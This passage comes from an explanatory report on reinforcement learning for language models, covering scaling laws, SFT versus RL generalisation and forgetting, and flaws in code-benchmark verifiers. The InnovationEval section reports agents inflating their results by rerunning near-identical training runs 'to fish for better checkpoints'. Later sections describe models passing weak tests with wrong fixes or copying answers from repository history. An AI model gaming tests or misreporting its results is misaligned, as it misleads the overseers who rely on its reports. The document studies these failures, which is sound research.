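The first term is the model's score at a reference level of 10²⁰ operations of reinforcement learning, and it rises as L falls. The second term, g, is how much the score rises with each tenfold increase in C. It grows with the amount of pretraining data and, more weakly, with model size. A better-pretrained model therefore scores higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning and improves faster with more of it.

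The law also predicts diminishing returns. If each tenfold increase adds the same amount, an extra unit of compute adds half as much once the budget has doubled. That favours reinforcement learning while its share is small. Shen and colleagues searched for the division of each budget that gave the best predicted score. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% at budgets that suit a 50-million-parameter model to about 28% at budgets that suit a 680-million-parameter model. In the actual runs of the smallest model, with 20 million parameters, the best share rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. The optimum is fairly flat, so a slightly different share would score almost as well.

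These percentages depend on measuring success at the first attempt. On pass@16, reinforcement learning helped the larger models little and sometimes hurt them slightly, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute. On hard puzzles, training sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had almost never chosen, but it also reinforced wrong ones. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues reported therefore affects how to divide compute. A developer who cares about finding a solution within many attempts should put more of the budget into pretraining.

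The law predicted runs left out of the fit well, with a typical error of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Shen and colleagues left out every run of the largest model, the error on those runs was 0.05, so predictions for still larger models are less reliable. The formula also has no ceiling, which can't be right for long runs. Shen and colleagues could estimate ceilings only for the 20-million-parameter model. These ranged from 0.12 to 0.47 and were higher with better pretraining, which fits what Khatri and colleagues found when they changed the base model.

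A language model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics. Versions pretrained on more tokens, from 10 billion up to 200 billion, scored higher after reinforcement learning and improved faster. But Shen and colleagues didn't work out the best division of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning for this model, and they warn against treating the chess percentages as predictions for language models. Chess needs a vocabulary of only 81 tokens and no knowledge of the world, so a chess model has much less to learn in pretraining. The best share for reinforcement learning might therefore be lower in language than in chess, though a larger total budget would raise it.

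### What laboratories spend

R1-Zero's 3.75% is one of the few definite figures. Khatri and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3, and by a similar factor between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. To calculate reinforcement learning's share from these growth rates, one would also need to know how much compute each company initially used for it and how much it used for pretraining.

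Any figure for reinforcement learning's share of o3's training compute is therefore a guess. If o1 had the same ratio as R1-Zero, and o3 used ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o1 on a base model that took the same compute to pretrain, then reinforcement learning would be 37.5% of o3's pretraining compute, or about 27% of the two combined. Both assumptions could easily be wrong, and the result being close to the best share in chess doesn't support them. Any percentage for the leading models of 2026 is also a guess unless the developer discloses the compute for both stages.

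Reinforcement learning's share of training compute depends on whether compute is measured in GPU-hours or arithmetic operations, so even a disclosed share would need careful interpretation. Shen and colleagues count about ten operations per parameter for each token in reinforcement learning and six in pretraining, because in reinforcement learning the model has to generate the text before it can learn from it. Generating text one token at a time also uses the chips less efficiently, so reinforcement learning takes a larger share of GPU time than of operations.

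The guess for o3 shows why Ord expects the rapid growth to end. A company that spends 3.75% as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining can increase reinforcement learning tenfold and raise its total training bill by only about a third. A second tenfold increase would bring reinforcement learning to almost four times the cost of pretraining. Unless the budget for everything else also grew, most of the money would then go to reinforcement learning, which yields the fewest bits per hour.

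## Whether the gains carry over to other tasks and survive further training

Ord guessed that reinforcement learning produces deep skill in the tasks it covers and few gains elsewhere. If so, its gains could be large but not durable. A durable gain should carry over to tasks outside the training set, leave older abilities intact and hold up in real work. Researchers have tested the first two properties by comparing SFT and reinforcement learning on the same model. The evidence about real work comes from finished models trained with both methods, so it is hard to attribute the results to either one.

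### Changing the rules after training

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment on transfer, reported in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which accepts text and images, on two tasks and then changed the rules of those tasks.

The first task is a card game. The model gets four cards and must write an equation that uses each card once and equals 24. In training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt always stated which rule applied. For example, with a king, a six and two fours, 10 + 6 + 4 + 4 makes 24 under the training rule. Under the test rule that sum is 27, so the model needs a different equation, such as 4 × (13 − 6) − 4.

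The second task is to follow written directions through the streets of a real city. The model turned by compass direction ("northeast") in training and by relative direction ("slightly right") in the test.

Chu and colleagues first trained the model with SFT, then continued from that same starting point with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal compute. During reinforcement learning, a verifier scored each answer and returned written feedback, and the model could try again. The table gives accuracy under the changed rules, measured over whole hands for the card game and single steps for navigation.

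| Task with changed rules | Starting point | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation from images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Changes in appearance gave a similar result. After training on black suits only, the model's score on red suits rose from 23.6% to 41.2% with reinforcement learning and fell to 13.7% with SFT. After training on routes in New York, its score on routes in cities around the world rose from 16.7% to 77.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 11.1% with SFT.

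The paper's title is stronger than some of these results justify. Reinforcement learning added only 3 to 3.5 points under the new card rule, and most of the gap between the methods came from the drop in performance after SFT. The 1.3% in navigation is especially odd, because a model choosing at random among a few permitted turns would do better. Most likely the model kept answering in compass directions. It may still have been able to find the way but no longer followed the instructions.

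Reinforcement learning also depended on its set-up. Every run that skipped the first round of SFT failed, because the original Llama model wrote long, rambling answers that the verifier couldn't score. Reinforcement learning couldn't undo the effects of too much SFT either. With the same compute, accuracy under the new card rule rose more when the model had more tries at each problem, by 5.99 points with ten verification steps compared with 0.48 points with one.

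### More varied examples

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) attribute much of SFT's reputation for poor generalization to training on fixed prompts. If kings count as 10 in every training example, the sentence that states the rule doesn't help the model predict the answer, so SFT doesn't teach it to use that sentence. When they varied the instructions during training, their models could follow unfamiliar ones and did no worse on the originals. Adding written-out reasoning to the examples also helped the models with harder problems. With both changes, SFT matched or surpassed the reinforcement learning baselines on their benchmarks.

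This shows that SFT can generalise given suitable examples. It doesn't fully explain the earlier result, because Chu and colleagues also used a single fixed rule in their reinforcement learning runs, and those models kept following instructions.

Two papers from 2026 suggest other reasons for the gap:

- *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that when models learn from long chains of thought, performance on other kinds of task first falls, then recovers and eventually passes the starting model. An experimenter who stops early would conclude that SFT doesn't generalise. The result also depends on good data and a capable model, and weaker models may copy only the surface of the reasoning, such as its length.
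- *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning generalises better in models that handle images, but looks for the cause in the training data and tries to narrow the gap by filtering the examples for SFT. GRPO already filters in a sense, since it learns nothing from unanimous groups of attempts.

Longer training doesn't always help. In the card game with images, more SFT made the model steadily worse, even at recognising the cards. Recovery may require training examples with long reasoning, which would fit what Lin and colleagues found.

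*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 open-weight models with strong mathematics scores on other kinds of reasoning, such as coding and planning, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation and following instructions. The gains carried over in some models but not in others. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, cite the paper as evidence that gains from reinforcement learning transfer better to related tasks than gains from SFT. That seems a reasonable reading, but a survey of finished models is weaker evidence than an experiment, because the models presumably differ in their data and starting points as well as in their training method.

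### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues focused on what happens to abilities a model already has. Neural networks often lose old skills while learning new ones, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and trained a robot-control model with 7 billion parameters to pick up a can in simulation. For each task they used the same prompts for SFT and GRPO, and trained dozens of models with different settings. GRPO used a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. They then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, covering areas such as common sense, factual knowledge and programming, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

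Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the new task while scores on the old tasks hardly changed, whereas SFT could raise accuracy on the new task equally well but cost models much of their earlier ability. The loss was worst in mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp drop on other tasks.

Their explanation uses the KL divergence, which earlier served as a penalty in reinforcement learning. For two probability distributions P and Q over possible outputs y, it is

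KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log₂ (P(y) / Q(y)).

It is zero if the two distributions are identical and large if P often produces outputs that are unlikely under Q. Swapping P and Q generally changes the value.

Suppose a model answers a question with A 60% of the time, with B 10% of the time and with something wrong 30% of the time, and that A and B are both correct. There are many ways for it to become perfect, and they lie at different distances from where it started:

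| New behaviour | KL(new ‖ old) |
|---|---|
| A 86%, B 14% | 0.51 bits |
| always A | 0.74 bits |
| always B | 3.32 bits |

The first row is what remains after deleting the wrong answers and rescaling, as rejection sampling does. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other distribution with perfect accuracy is closer to the old one. They also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards ends at the closest perfectly accurate distribution that the model can represent, a principle called "RL's razor". SFT trains the model to match its examples, so if the examples always use B, the model moves much further than it has to.

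To test whether this distance governs forgetting, they used a three-layer network small enough to train fully. The network had already learned to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and they trained it further on the digits alone. In this further training it only had to tell odd from even, so any even label counted as correct for a picture of a 4. They measured forgetting by how much worse it became at classifying clothing.

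The KL divergence from the starting model, measured only on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method the researchers used. The change in the network's weights explained between 34% and 58%, depending on the measure. For the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%. The researchers attribute this weaker fit to noisy estimates.

Two further tests are more convincing than the correlation. In the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate which correct labels were closest to the network's own predictions. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. And when they fine-tuned a model on the outputs of another model trained with reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model kept its old abilities as well as the other had. So SFT doesn't have to cause forgetting if someone can find the right examples.

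The proof concerns KL(new ‖ old), but the best predictor in the measurements was KL(old ‖ new). KL(new ‖ old) did nearly as well, at 93%. Nobody knows why moving a model far on one task damages its performance on others, and Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the law might not hold in the largest models.

They varied how a model learned its new skill, but not how it had learned its old ones. Once the next stage of training begins, a skill learned through RLVR becomes one of the old skills, and their law gives no reason to expect it to survive a careless round of SFT better than a skill learned through imitation.

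### The verifier or the model's own outputs

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in at least two ways that could protect old abilities. It trains on the model's own outputs, and it makes wrong outputs less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these differences separately by comparing four methods on the chemistry questions. One of the methods, "1–0 Reinforce", amounts to rejection sampling with fresh attempts. Another, SimPO, contrasts correct and incorrect answers from other sources.

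| Method | Whose answers | Pushes down wrong answers? | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | the model's own | yes | little |
| 1–0 Reinforce | the model's own | no | little |
| SimPO | others' | yes | much |
| SFT | others' | no | much |

The model's own outputs made the difference. This contradicts Lai and colleagues, who had credited learning from wrong answers. But both successful methods used correctness to decide what to reinforce, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen without a verifier.

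On-policy distillation comes closer to showing that. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) compares ordinary distillation to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games seldom reach the positions a novice gets into. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes its own answer and a stronger model grades each token.

Each token's grade is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for it divided by the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher's probability is 0.9, the token scores log₂(0.9 / 0.5), or +0.85. If the teacher's probability is only 0.01, it scores −5.6. The average score over the student's own writing is minus the KL divergence from student to teacher, so raising it brings the student closer to the teacher in the situations that arise when the student writes.

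On-policy distillation grades each token, so an answer of 10,000 tokens receives 10,000 grades, whereas a verifier would return a single verdict. According to *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a commentary on later work, Thinking Machines Lab reported that the method was 50 to 100 times as efficient as reinforcement learning. This figure applies only if a good teacher already exists.

On-policy distillation needs no verifier. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) reports a small experiment with a Qwen3.5 model in which a student learned its teacher's habit of reasoning more briefly without any reward for the task, and its performance held up. *The Policy Gradient, Bias, and Variance of OPD*, by Fu, Huang and colleagues, lists Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose developers have reported using on-policy distillation or something close to it, and describes the method as a complement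 to reinforcement learning. However, *On Policy Distillation* describes the method's token-by-token estimate as surprisingly brittle on long tasks.

So the advantage in retention seems to come from staying close to the starting model, and training on the model's own outputs is a convenient way to do that. A verifier is useful for identifying better outputs when no teacher can, but it isn't needed to stay close to the starting model.

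The cause of reinforcement learning's advantage in transfer is harder to identify. Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning in the card game trained the model on its own answers, used a verifier's verdicts and let the model try again. Chu and colleagues didn't vary the first two separately. If SFT mainly damaged the model's ability to follow instructions, their result is partly about forgetting. Staying close to the starting model would explain why reinforcement learning didn't do this damage, but it wouldn't explain the jump from 16.7% to 77.8% on streets in other cities, which looks like a skill that transferred.

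### Research as a test of real work

Robotics researchers call it a sim-to-real gap when a robot performs well in the simulator where it trained but badly in the real world. Language models may have a similar gap between their training environments and real use.

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests for this by asking an agent to invent a new post-training technique that beats a strong existing baseline (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The standard for success is a human paper that the model has never seen. The first version used the paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

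Neither came close to matching SDPO's improvement. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of that improvement, apparently by copying earlier methods it had access to. Its technique also slowed training, and Owen and Bye credit it with 15% after adjusting for this. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

Both models nevertheless reported inflated results. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which raises the best score by chance. If a useless method is run ten times, its best score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above its true score. Fable 5 wrote that its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

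Newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper did not fully solve the task either. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, and Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and the model still fell short of the original result, so coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty.

This result covers one task and a handful of models, so the percentages could be quite different for another paper. It is still informative because the task had a numerical score. The agents could measure their progress, and agents are already fairly good at optimising a given number. But they could not choose experiments well over a long project where each one is expensive.

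A test without a numerical target produced similar failures. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the questions behind two unpublished papers. The papers' authors rejected both results. They found some of the agents' proposed directions impressive, but the agents had dropped these after trying them on poor or synthetic data. Both agents also stopped with more than half of their API budget unspent. The authors knew that an AI had written the papers they reviewed and may have preferred their own approach, but that wouldn't explain the unspent budget.

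Results look much better on shorter tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These are the company's estimates of its own agents, but they are hard to reconcile with the view that gains stay confined to training environments.

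In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three researchers what the most likely technical reason would be if AI had not transformed the world by 2036. Millidge answered that it would be a persistent sim-to-real gap, in which models become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or an environment but still don't generalise beyond it. He thought this unlikely because reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent in practice.

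John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Millidge's scenario but emphasized bottlenecks more. A model can write far more code than a person without making that person 100 times as productive, because work slows down wherever the model has poor judgment or can't check itself well. He said people greet each new model as AGI, but after a month or so it starts to feel dumb. Charlie O'Neill, who heads model training at the company Baseten, asked instead how far the current approach, transformers plus reinforcement learning, is from the best learner that could run on a chip.

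Schulman's account fits the research tests best. The agents could write code and run experiments, and they failed mostly at deciding which results to trust and when to change direction. The tests don't show whether more verifiers would help, because every model had learned by both imitation and reinforcement learning, and nobody has published the same tests on the models as they were before reinforcement learning.

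## How verifiers for code are built and how often they err

Whether more verifiers would help depends partly on how good they are. Code seems easy to verify because a computer can run it, but whether it counts as correct depends on the tests. Programmers wrote many of those tests for a different purpose, to check one specific change to one project.

### From a merged change to a verdict

The usual method comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023. Its tasks come from GitHub, a site where programmers develop software together. Someone reports a bug in an "issue", a developer responds with a "pull request" containing new code and usually new tests, and the project's maintainers merge it. The merged code, known as the gold patch, serves as the reference solution.

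SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor from the data company Scale AI, has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the company builds and grades a task:

1. Engineers install the software, with everything it depends on, in a Docker container. This is a sealed package that should run the same way on any machine.
2. Scale searches the project's history for consecutive versions in which the later one fixes a bug or adds a feature.
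3. It keeps a change only if some new tests fail on the old code and pass on the new code. These fail-to-pass tests check for the fix. It also needs pass-to-pass tests, which pass on both versions and check that a patch leaves other features working.
4. People turn the developers' notes into a problem statement and a list of requirements.
5. The model receives the description and the old code and writes a patch. The grading software applies the patch and runs both sets of tests. The task counts as resolved only if every test passes.

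SWE-bench hides the tests from the model, which could otherwise write code that does nothing but pass them. Developers who train on such tasks also have to hide the fix. A container often includes the project's full history, which contains the fix, and models learn to look there. Careful developers therefore delete the history and block network access.

Verdicts on some tasks are still unreliable. Terminal-Bench (2025), a benchmark of command-line tasks, once included a task that required agents to download a YouTube video. YouTube kept changing its defences against bots, so a working solution could fail the next day. Of the 500 tasks in the human-checked version of SWE-bench, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* uses only the 484 that Epoch AI has validated on its own machines.

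The standard check on a new task is that its tests fail before the gold patch is applied and pass afterward. This shows that the tests reject the original code and accept one correct solution, but not whether they accept other correct solutions or reject incorrect patches.

### Training on R2E-Gym

R2E-Gym is a public collection of tasks of this kind, meant for training. *Arctic-SWE*, a recent paper from the data-storage company Snowflake, reports training Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 3,606 of the tasks without changing their descriptions or tests. After 340 updates, the model's success rate on a single attempt had risen from 47.4% to 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 25.0% to 38.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. The run used 43,520 attempts, so at one bit per verdict the tests supplied about 5.4 kilobytes of information.

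Good tests alone did not produce this result. Snowflake first tried two public training recipes on 160 tasks that the model could sometimes solve. With both recipes, the model's success rate reached about 70% and then dropped substantially, although it later recovered with one of them.

Part of the trouble was deciding what counted as a success. The software that passes a model's commands to the container often repairs a malformed command or offers a hint, and the attempt continues. If the final patch passes, training rewards the malformed command along with the rest of the attempt. Snowflake ended an attempt with no reward at the first invalid command. It inspected the model's raw output because the software was repairing errors before they were counted. With these rules and several fixes to the training system, the model solved about 96% of the 160 tasks and kept solving them.

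The accompanying paper, also called *Arctic-SWE* (2026), therefore warns that if a training recipe is badly tuned, nobody can tell whether a better score came from better tasks or from accidentally fixing the recipe. This warning applies to most claims about the value of a new set of environments.

### What a 10% error rate does

Suppose the tests for a task accept every correct program and 10% of wrong ones. If 20% of a model's attempts are correct, then out of 1,000 attempts the tests accept 200 correct programs and 80 wrong ones, so 71% of the accepted programs are correct. If 2% of attempts are correct, the tests accept 20 correct programs and 98 wrong ones, so only 17% of the accepted programs are correct.

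In general, if a share c of attempts is correct and the tests accept a share f of the wrong ones, the share of accepted programs that are correct is

c / (c + (1 − c) f).

| Attempts that are correct | Accepted programs that are correct, if f = 10% | The same, if f = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 20% | 71% | 96% |
| 2% | 17% | 67% |

Weak tests therefore do the most harm on hard problems, where the model also has the most to learn. For 90% of accepted programs to be correct, the tests can accept at most 2.8% of wrong programs when 20% of attempts are correct, but only 0.23% when 2% are.

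With rejection sampling at a success rate of 2%, 83% of the examples that the model learns to copy would be wrong. With GRPO at the same success rate and eight attempts per task, about 63% of groups would contain both accepted and rejected programs and so produce an update. Only 15% of groups would contain a correct program, so most updates would reinforce only wrong programs.

Random errors would be less serious. Suppose correct programs always passed and wrong ones had an independent 10% chance of passing on each run. The average pass rate would then be 0.1 + 0.9c, where c is the fraction of programs that are correct, and the model could raise it only by writing more correct programs. Training would be slower but would still favor correct programs.

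Tests usually return the same verdict on the same program, so if they accept 10% of wrong programs, those particular programs pass every time and the model can learn to write them. If 2% of a model's programs were correct at the start, and training simply removed the rejected programs and scaled up the rest, all of its programs would eventually pass the tests but only 17% would be correct.

### Wrong fixes that pass

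Snowflake's researchers looked for such programs in three public training sets. One example comes from Amaranth, a Python project. Python 3.11 had renamed a class from EnumMeta to EnumType, and someone filed an issue requesting the same change in Amaranth. The tests check only that something called EnumType exists, so a single line that makes EnumType a second name for EnumMeta passes all 20 tests without renaming anything.

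For each of 21,099 tasks, the researchers gave an AI agent the gold patch, the tests and a command line, and asked it to write a plausible but wrong fix that would pass the tests. The agent succeeded on 5,351 (30%) of the 17,861 tasks that met the usual standard.

This figure counts tasks with at least one known hole, whereas the 10% in the example is the share of wrong attempts that get through. The agent could see the tests, so it probably found holes that a model in training would seldom hit by chance. But the agent used a model with 27 billion parameters, and a stronger one might have found more. The count also depends on whether the agent correctly judged its fixes to be wrong.

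The better evidence is that fixing weak tests changed what models learned. Snowflake took 4,889 of the tasks with weak tests, had the agent strengthen the tests, and trained the model once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones. The model trained with the stronger tests did better on unseen problems at every checkpoint. After 200 steps, it had beaten the best result the other model reached in 350 steps.

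During training, the model with the original tests looked better. By step 250, it passed the tests on every attempt for 40.9% of its tasks, compared with 29.0% for the model with stronger tests. A developer who watched only the training reward would therefore have chosen the worse tests. Since the tasks were otherwise identical, Snowflake attributes the difference to fixes that passed the tests without fixing the bug.

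Snowflake also selected 7,500 tasks whose description, tests and gold patch agreed. Models trained on these scored 1.3 to 7.5 points higher, depending on the checkpoint, than models trained on 7,500 tasks that had failed its audit. The benefit over unfiltered data seems smaller. With the selected tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 65.0% on SWE-bench Verified, 3 points more than with the original R2E-Gym tasks, and it scored 38.3% on SWE-Bench Pro in both cases. The two datasets also differed in size and source, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests that a small model can still learn a good deal from imperfect tests.

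### Correct fixes that fail

The best-known audits of code benchmarks mostly found tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because the original SWE-bench contained unfair tasks. It had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems, and kept 500. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or 82 problems:

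- In 49, the tests were too narrow and insisted on details that the description never mentioned. One issue asked for pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of code, to show Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests even start.
- In 26, the tests were too wide and checked for features that the description left out. One pull request for SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three separate issues in the same function. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.
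- The remaining 7 had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems that OpenAI audited. It did not audit the other 362 problems in the benchmark, and the 82 flawed ones it found are 16.4% of all 500. Its method of selection also favoured problems whose tests reject correct fixes. If tests accept a wrong fix, models appear to solve the problem, so it would rarely be among the 138. The audit therefore gives a minimum for how many problems have tests that reject correct fixes, but it gives little evidence about how many have tests that accept wrong ones.

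Even the minimum number of flawed tasks was enough to make the benchmark unreliable for measuring the top models. The highest score at the time was 80.9%, which left about 95 failures, and flawed tasks could account for most of them.

Narrow tests can also reward imitation in a system meant to replace it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that the web framework Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, so the test rewarded it for remembering what a particular programmer had written. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory, so a high score partly reflected exposure to the benchmark.

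Training sets also contain tests that reject reasonable fixes. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports an audit of the 2,265 usable, distinct tasks among the 2,438 in the *SWE-Gym* training set. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each working through its own coding agent, wrote alternative fixes and ran the tests on them. The tests rejected a reasonable alternative in 1,091 tasks, or 48%.

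Running the code proves that the tests reject the alternative, but deciding whether it is reasonable still depends on a model's judgment. Both models agreed in 963 of the 1,091 cases. As with Snowflake's count, finding one rejected fix doesn't show how often ordinary attempts fail unfairly.

In training, such errors are often only wasteful. If the tests reject nearly everything, all attempts in a group fail and GRPO provides no training signal from the task. The errors do more damage if the tests also accept wrong programs. In the earlier example with 20% correct attempts, suppose the tests also rejected four out of five correct programs. Out of 1,000 attempts, they would then accept 40 correct programs and 80 wrong ones, so the share of accepted programs that are correct would fall from 71% to 33%.

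### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Deng, Da and colleagues at Scale had tried to prevent the same flaws. *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that a professional engineer reviewed every task, clarified the description and removed ambiguous tests. In July 2026, OpenAI audited the benchmark's 731 public tasks and withdrew its recommendation.

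OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, their tests and models' attempts. One review, in which AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, found 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. A separate review, in which five engineers examined each flagged task, found 249 broken, or 34.1%.

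Narrow and wide tests appeared again, along with two other faults: some tests checked too little, so incomplete fixes could pass, and some descriptions pointed towards the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the Open Library project, in which the description asked for one space but the hidden test expected two. The human reviewers and the agents differed most over tests that checked too little, which the humans chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents chose in 4.1%.

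Models can pass broken tasks. The best score on the public tasks had reached 80.3%, or about 587 of the 731. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the leading model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Using the agents' count of broken tasks, it must have passed at least 56. Lax tests would explain some of these passes, as would memory or copying the answer from the project's history, which led the analytics firm Artificial Analysis to drop the benchmark in June. Removing the broken tasks could therefore raise some models' scores and lower others'.

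OpenAI concluded that pull requests are a poor basis for benchmarks, because their tests validate one specific change instead of defining what any solution must do. It wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks from scratch. Scale Labs accepts that benchmarks built on GitHub issues have real limitations, but it wants to keep improving SWE-Bench Pro rather than retire it. On 22 September 2026 it released SWE-Bench Pro V2, which it calls cleaner and harder to game.

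Outsiders can't easily judge between the two positions because, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, OpenAI published neither audit's labels for individual tasks. Without them, nobody else can check the decisions or recalculate old scores on the sound tasks. He proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, and a second score on any cleaner subset.

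One result suggests that pull requests can work as a source of tasks if they are filtered enough. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes SnowPR, which is built from the company's private code. Snowflake started with thousands of merged changes and kept 65 tasks, each of which passed 11 automatic checks and survived an attempt to find faults in it. The best agent solved 62 of the 65 at least once in three tries, so at most three tasks can have tests that are impossible to pass. The result doesn't show whether the tests accepted any wrong patches.

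### Saying too much in the description

A benchmark can compensate for a narrow test by telling the model what the test checks for, as SWE-Bench Pro does with its lists of requirements. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that these lists frequently go far beyond what the tests need and prescribe details that no test checks. A patch can then pass without meeting all the requirements.

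Detailed requirements also change the task. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* quotes a SWE-Bench Pro description of a new feature that runs to 6,008 characters and names about 39 pieces of code. A model that follows it fills in a design somebody else has chosen. Snorkel sells data for AI development and offers its own benchmark as an alternative, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the example fairly illustrates the trade-off. The tests may reject correct solutions if the description is short, but adding detail reveals how the human solution works.

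The SWE-Gym audit shows how hard it is to add a task's missing requirement without giving away the solution. The researchers tried to repair tasks this way. Two models then checked for leaks, and the repaired task had to pass the audit again. Of 588 attempts, 184 (31%) succeeded.

### Other ways to judge a program

Competition problems avoid many of these difficulties because they specify inputs and required outputs exactly, so no test depends on the name of a function. The hard part is choosing inputs, since a program that fails only on an empty list, or takes too long on a very large one, will pass unless some test uses such a list. HardTests and CodeContests+, both from 2025, use language models to help generate tests for these problems. Programs already known to be correct can supply the expected outputs. Contest sites also hold past submissions with known verdicts, so developers can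 count how many correct submissions a set of tests accepts and how many wrong ones it rejects. Repository tasks have no such collection of submissions, so auditors have to write alternative fixes themselves.

An existing program can also define what is correct. In Meta's ProgramBench, released in May 2026, an agent receives a compiled program that it can run but not read, and must write new code that behaves the same way. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* explains that another agent wrote the tests by exploring the original. Each test must pass on the original and fail on a dummy. The agent doing the task can run the original to settle questions that the documentation leaves open. But a dummy is presumably easy to reject, so this check, like the usual comparison with unchanged code, gives little evidence that the tests catch subtle errors.

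CURE, another 2025 method, trains a model to write both code and tests, and runs the programs against the tests. A useful test accepts good programs and rejects bad ones. The method still needs an independent way to establish which programs are good, because a program could pass a wrong test if both reflect the same misreading of the problem.

Two designs deal with narrow tests by looking at the repository or the submission first:

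- Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues propose a method in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, which Scale Labs published in January 2026. An agent inspects the repository and writes a rubric, a list of criteria for that task, against which a model grades the patch.
- Snorkel uses an agent that writes tests to fit each submitted solution, following instructions from experts. It can test what the code does whatever the new function is called.

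Both should be fairer to unusual solutions, but their verdicts depend on a model's judgment of what matters, so they lose part of what makes a test attractive as a verifier. A rubric that doesn't cover an error will accept a solution containing it, just as a weak test does.

SWE-RL, a 2025 method from Meta, rewards a model according to how closely the text of its patch resembles the human-written one, without running the code. Nobody has to build a container, and the model still learns from its own attempts. But because the reward measures imitation, a correct fix with a different design scores poorly, and a near copy with one wrong character scores almost full marks.

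For the Amaranth issue, running tests and measuring similarity to the human patch can give opposite results. The one-line alias passes every test, but it should score badly on similarity if the human patch renamed the class throughout. A patch that copied nearly all of the human changes but introduced a typing error would score well on similarity and probably crash when run.

| Method | What defines a correct program | A correct but unusual program | A plausible but wrong program |
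|---|---|---|---|
| Tests from a pull request | one developer's tests | fails if the tests assume unstated details | passes if no test covers the error |
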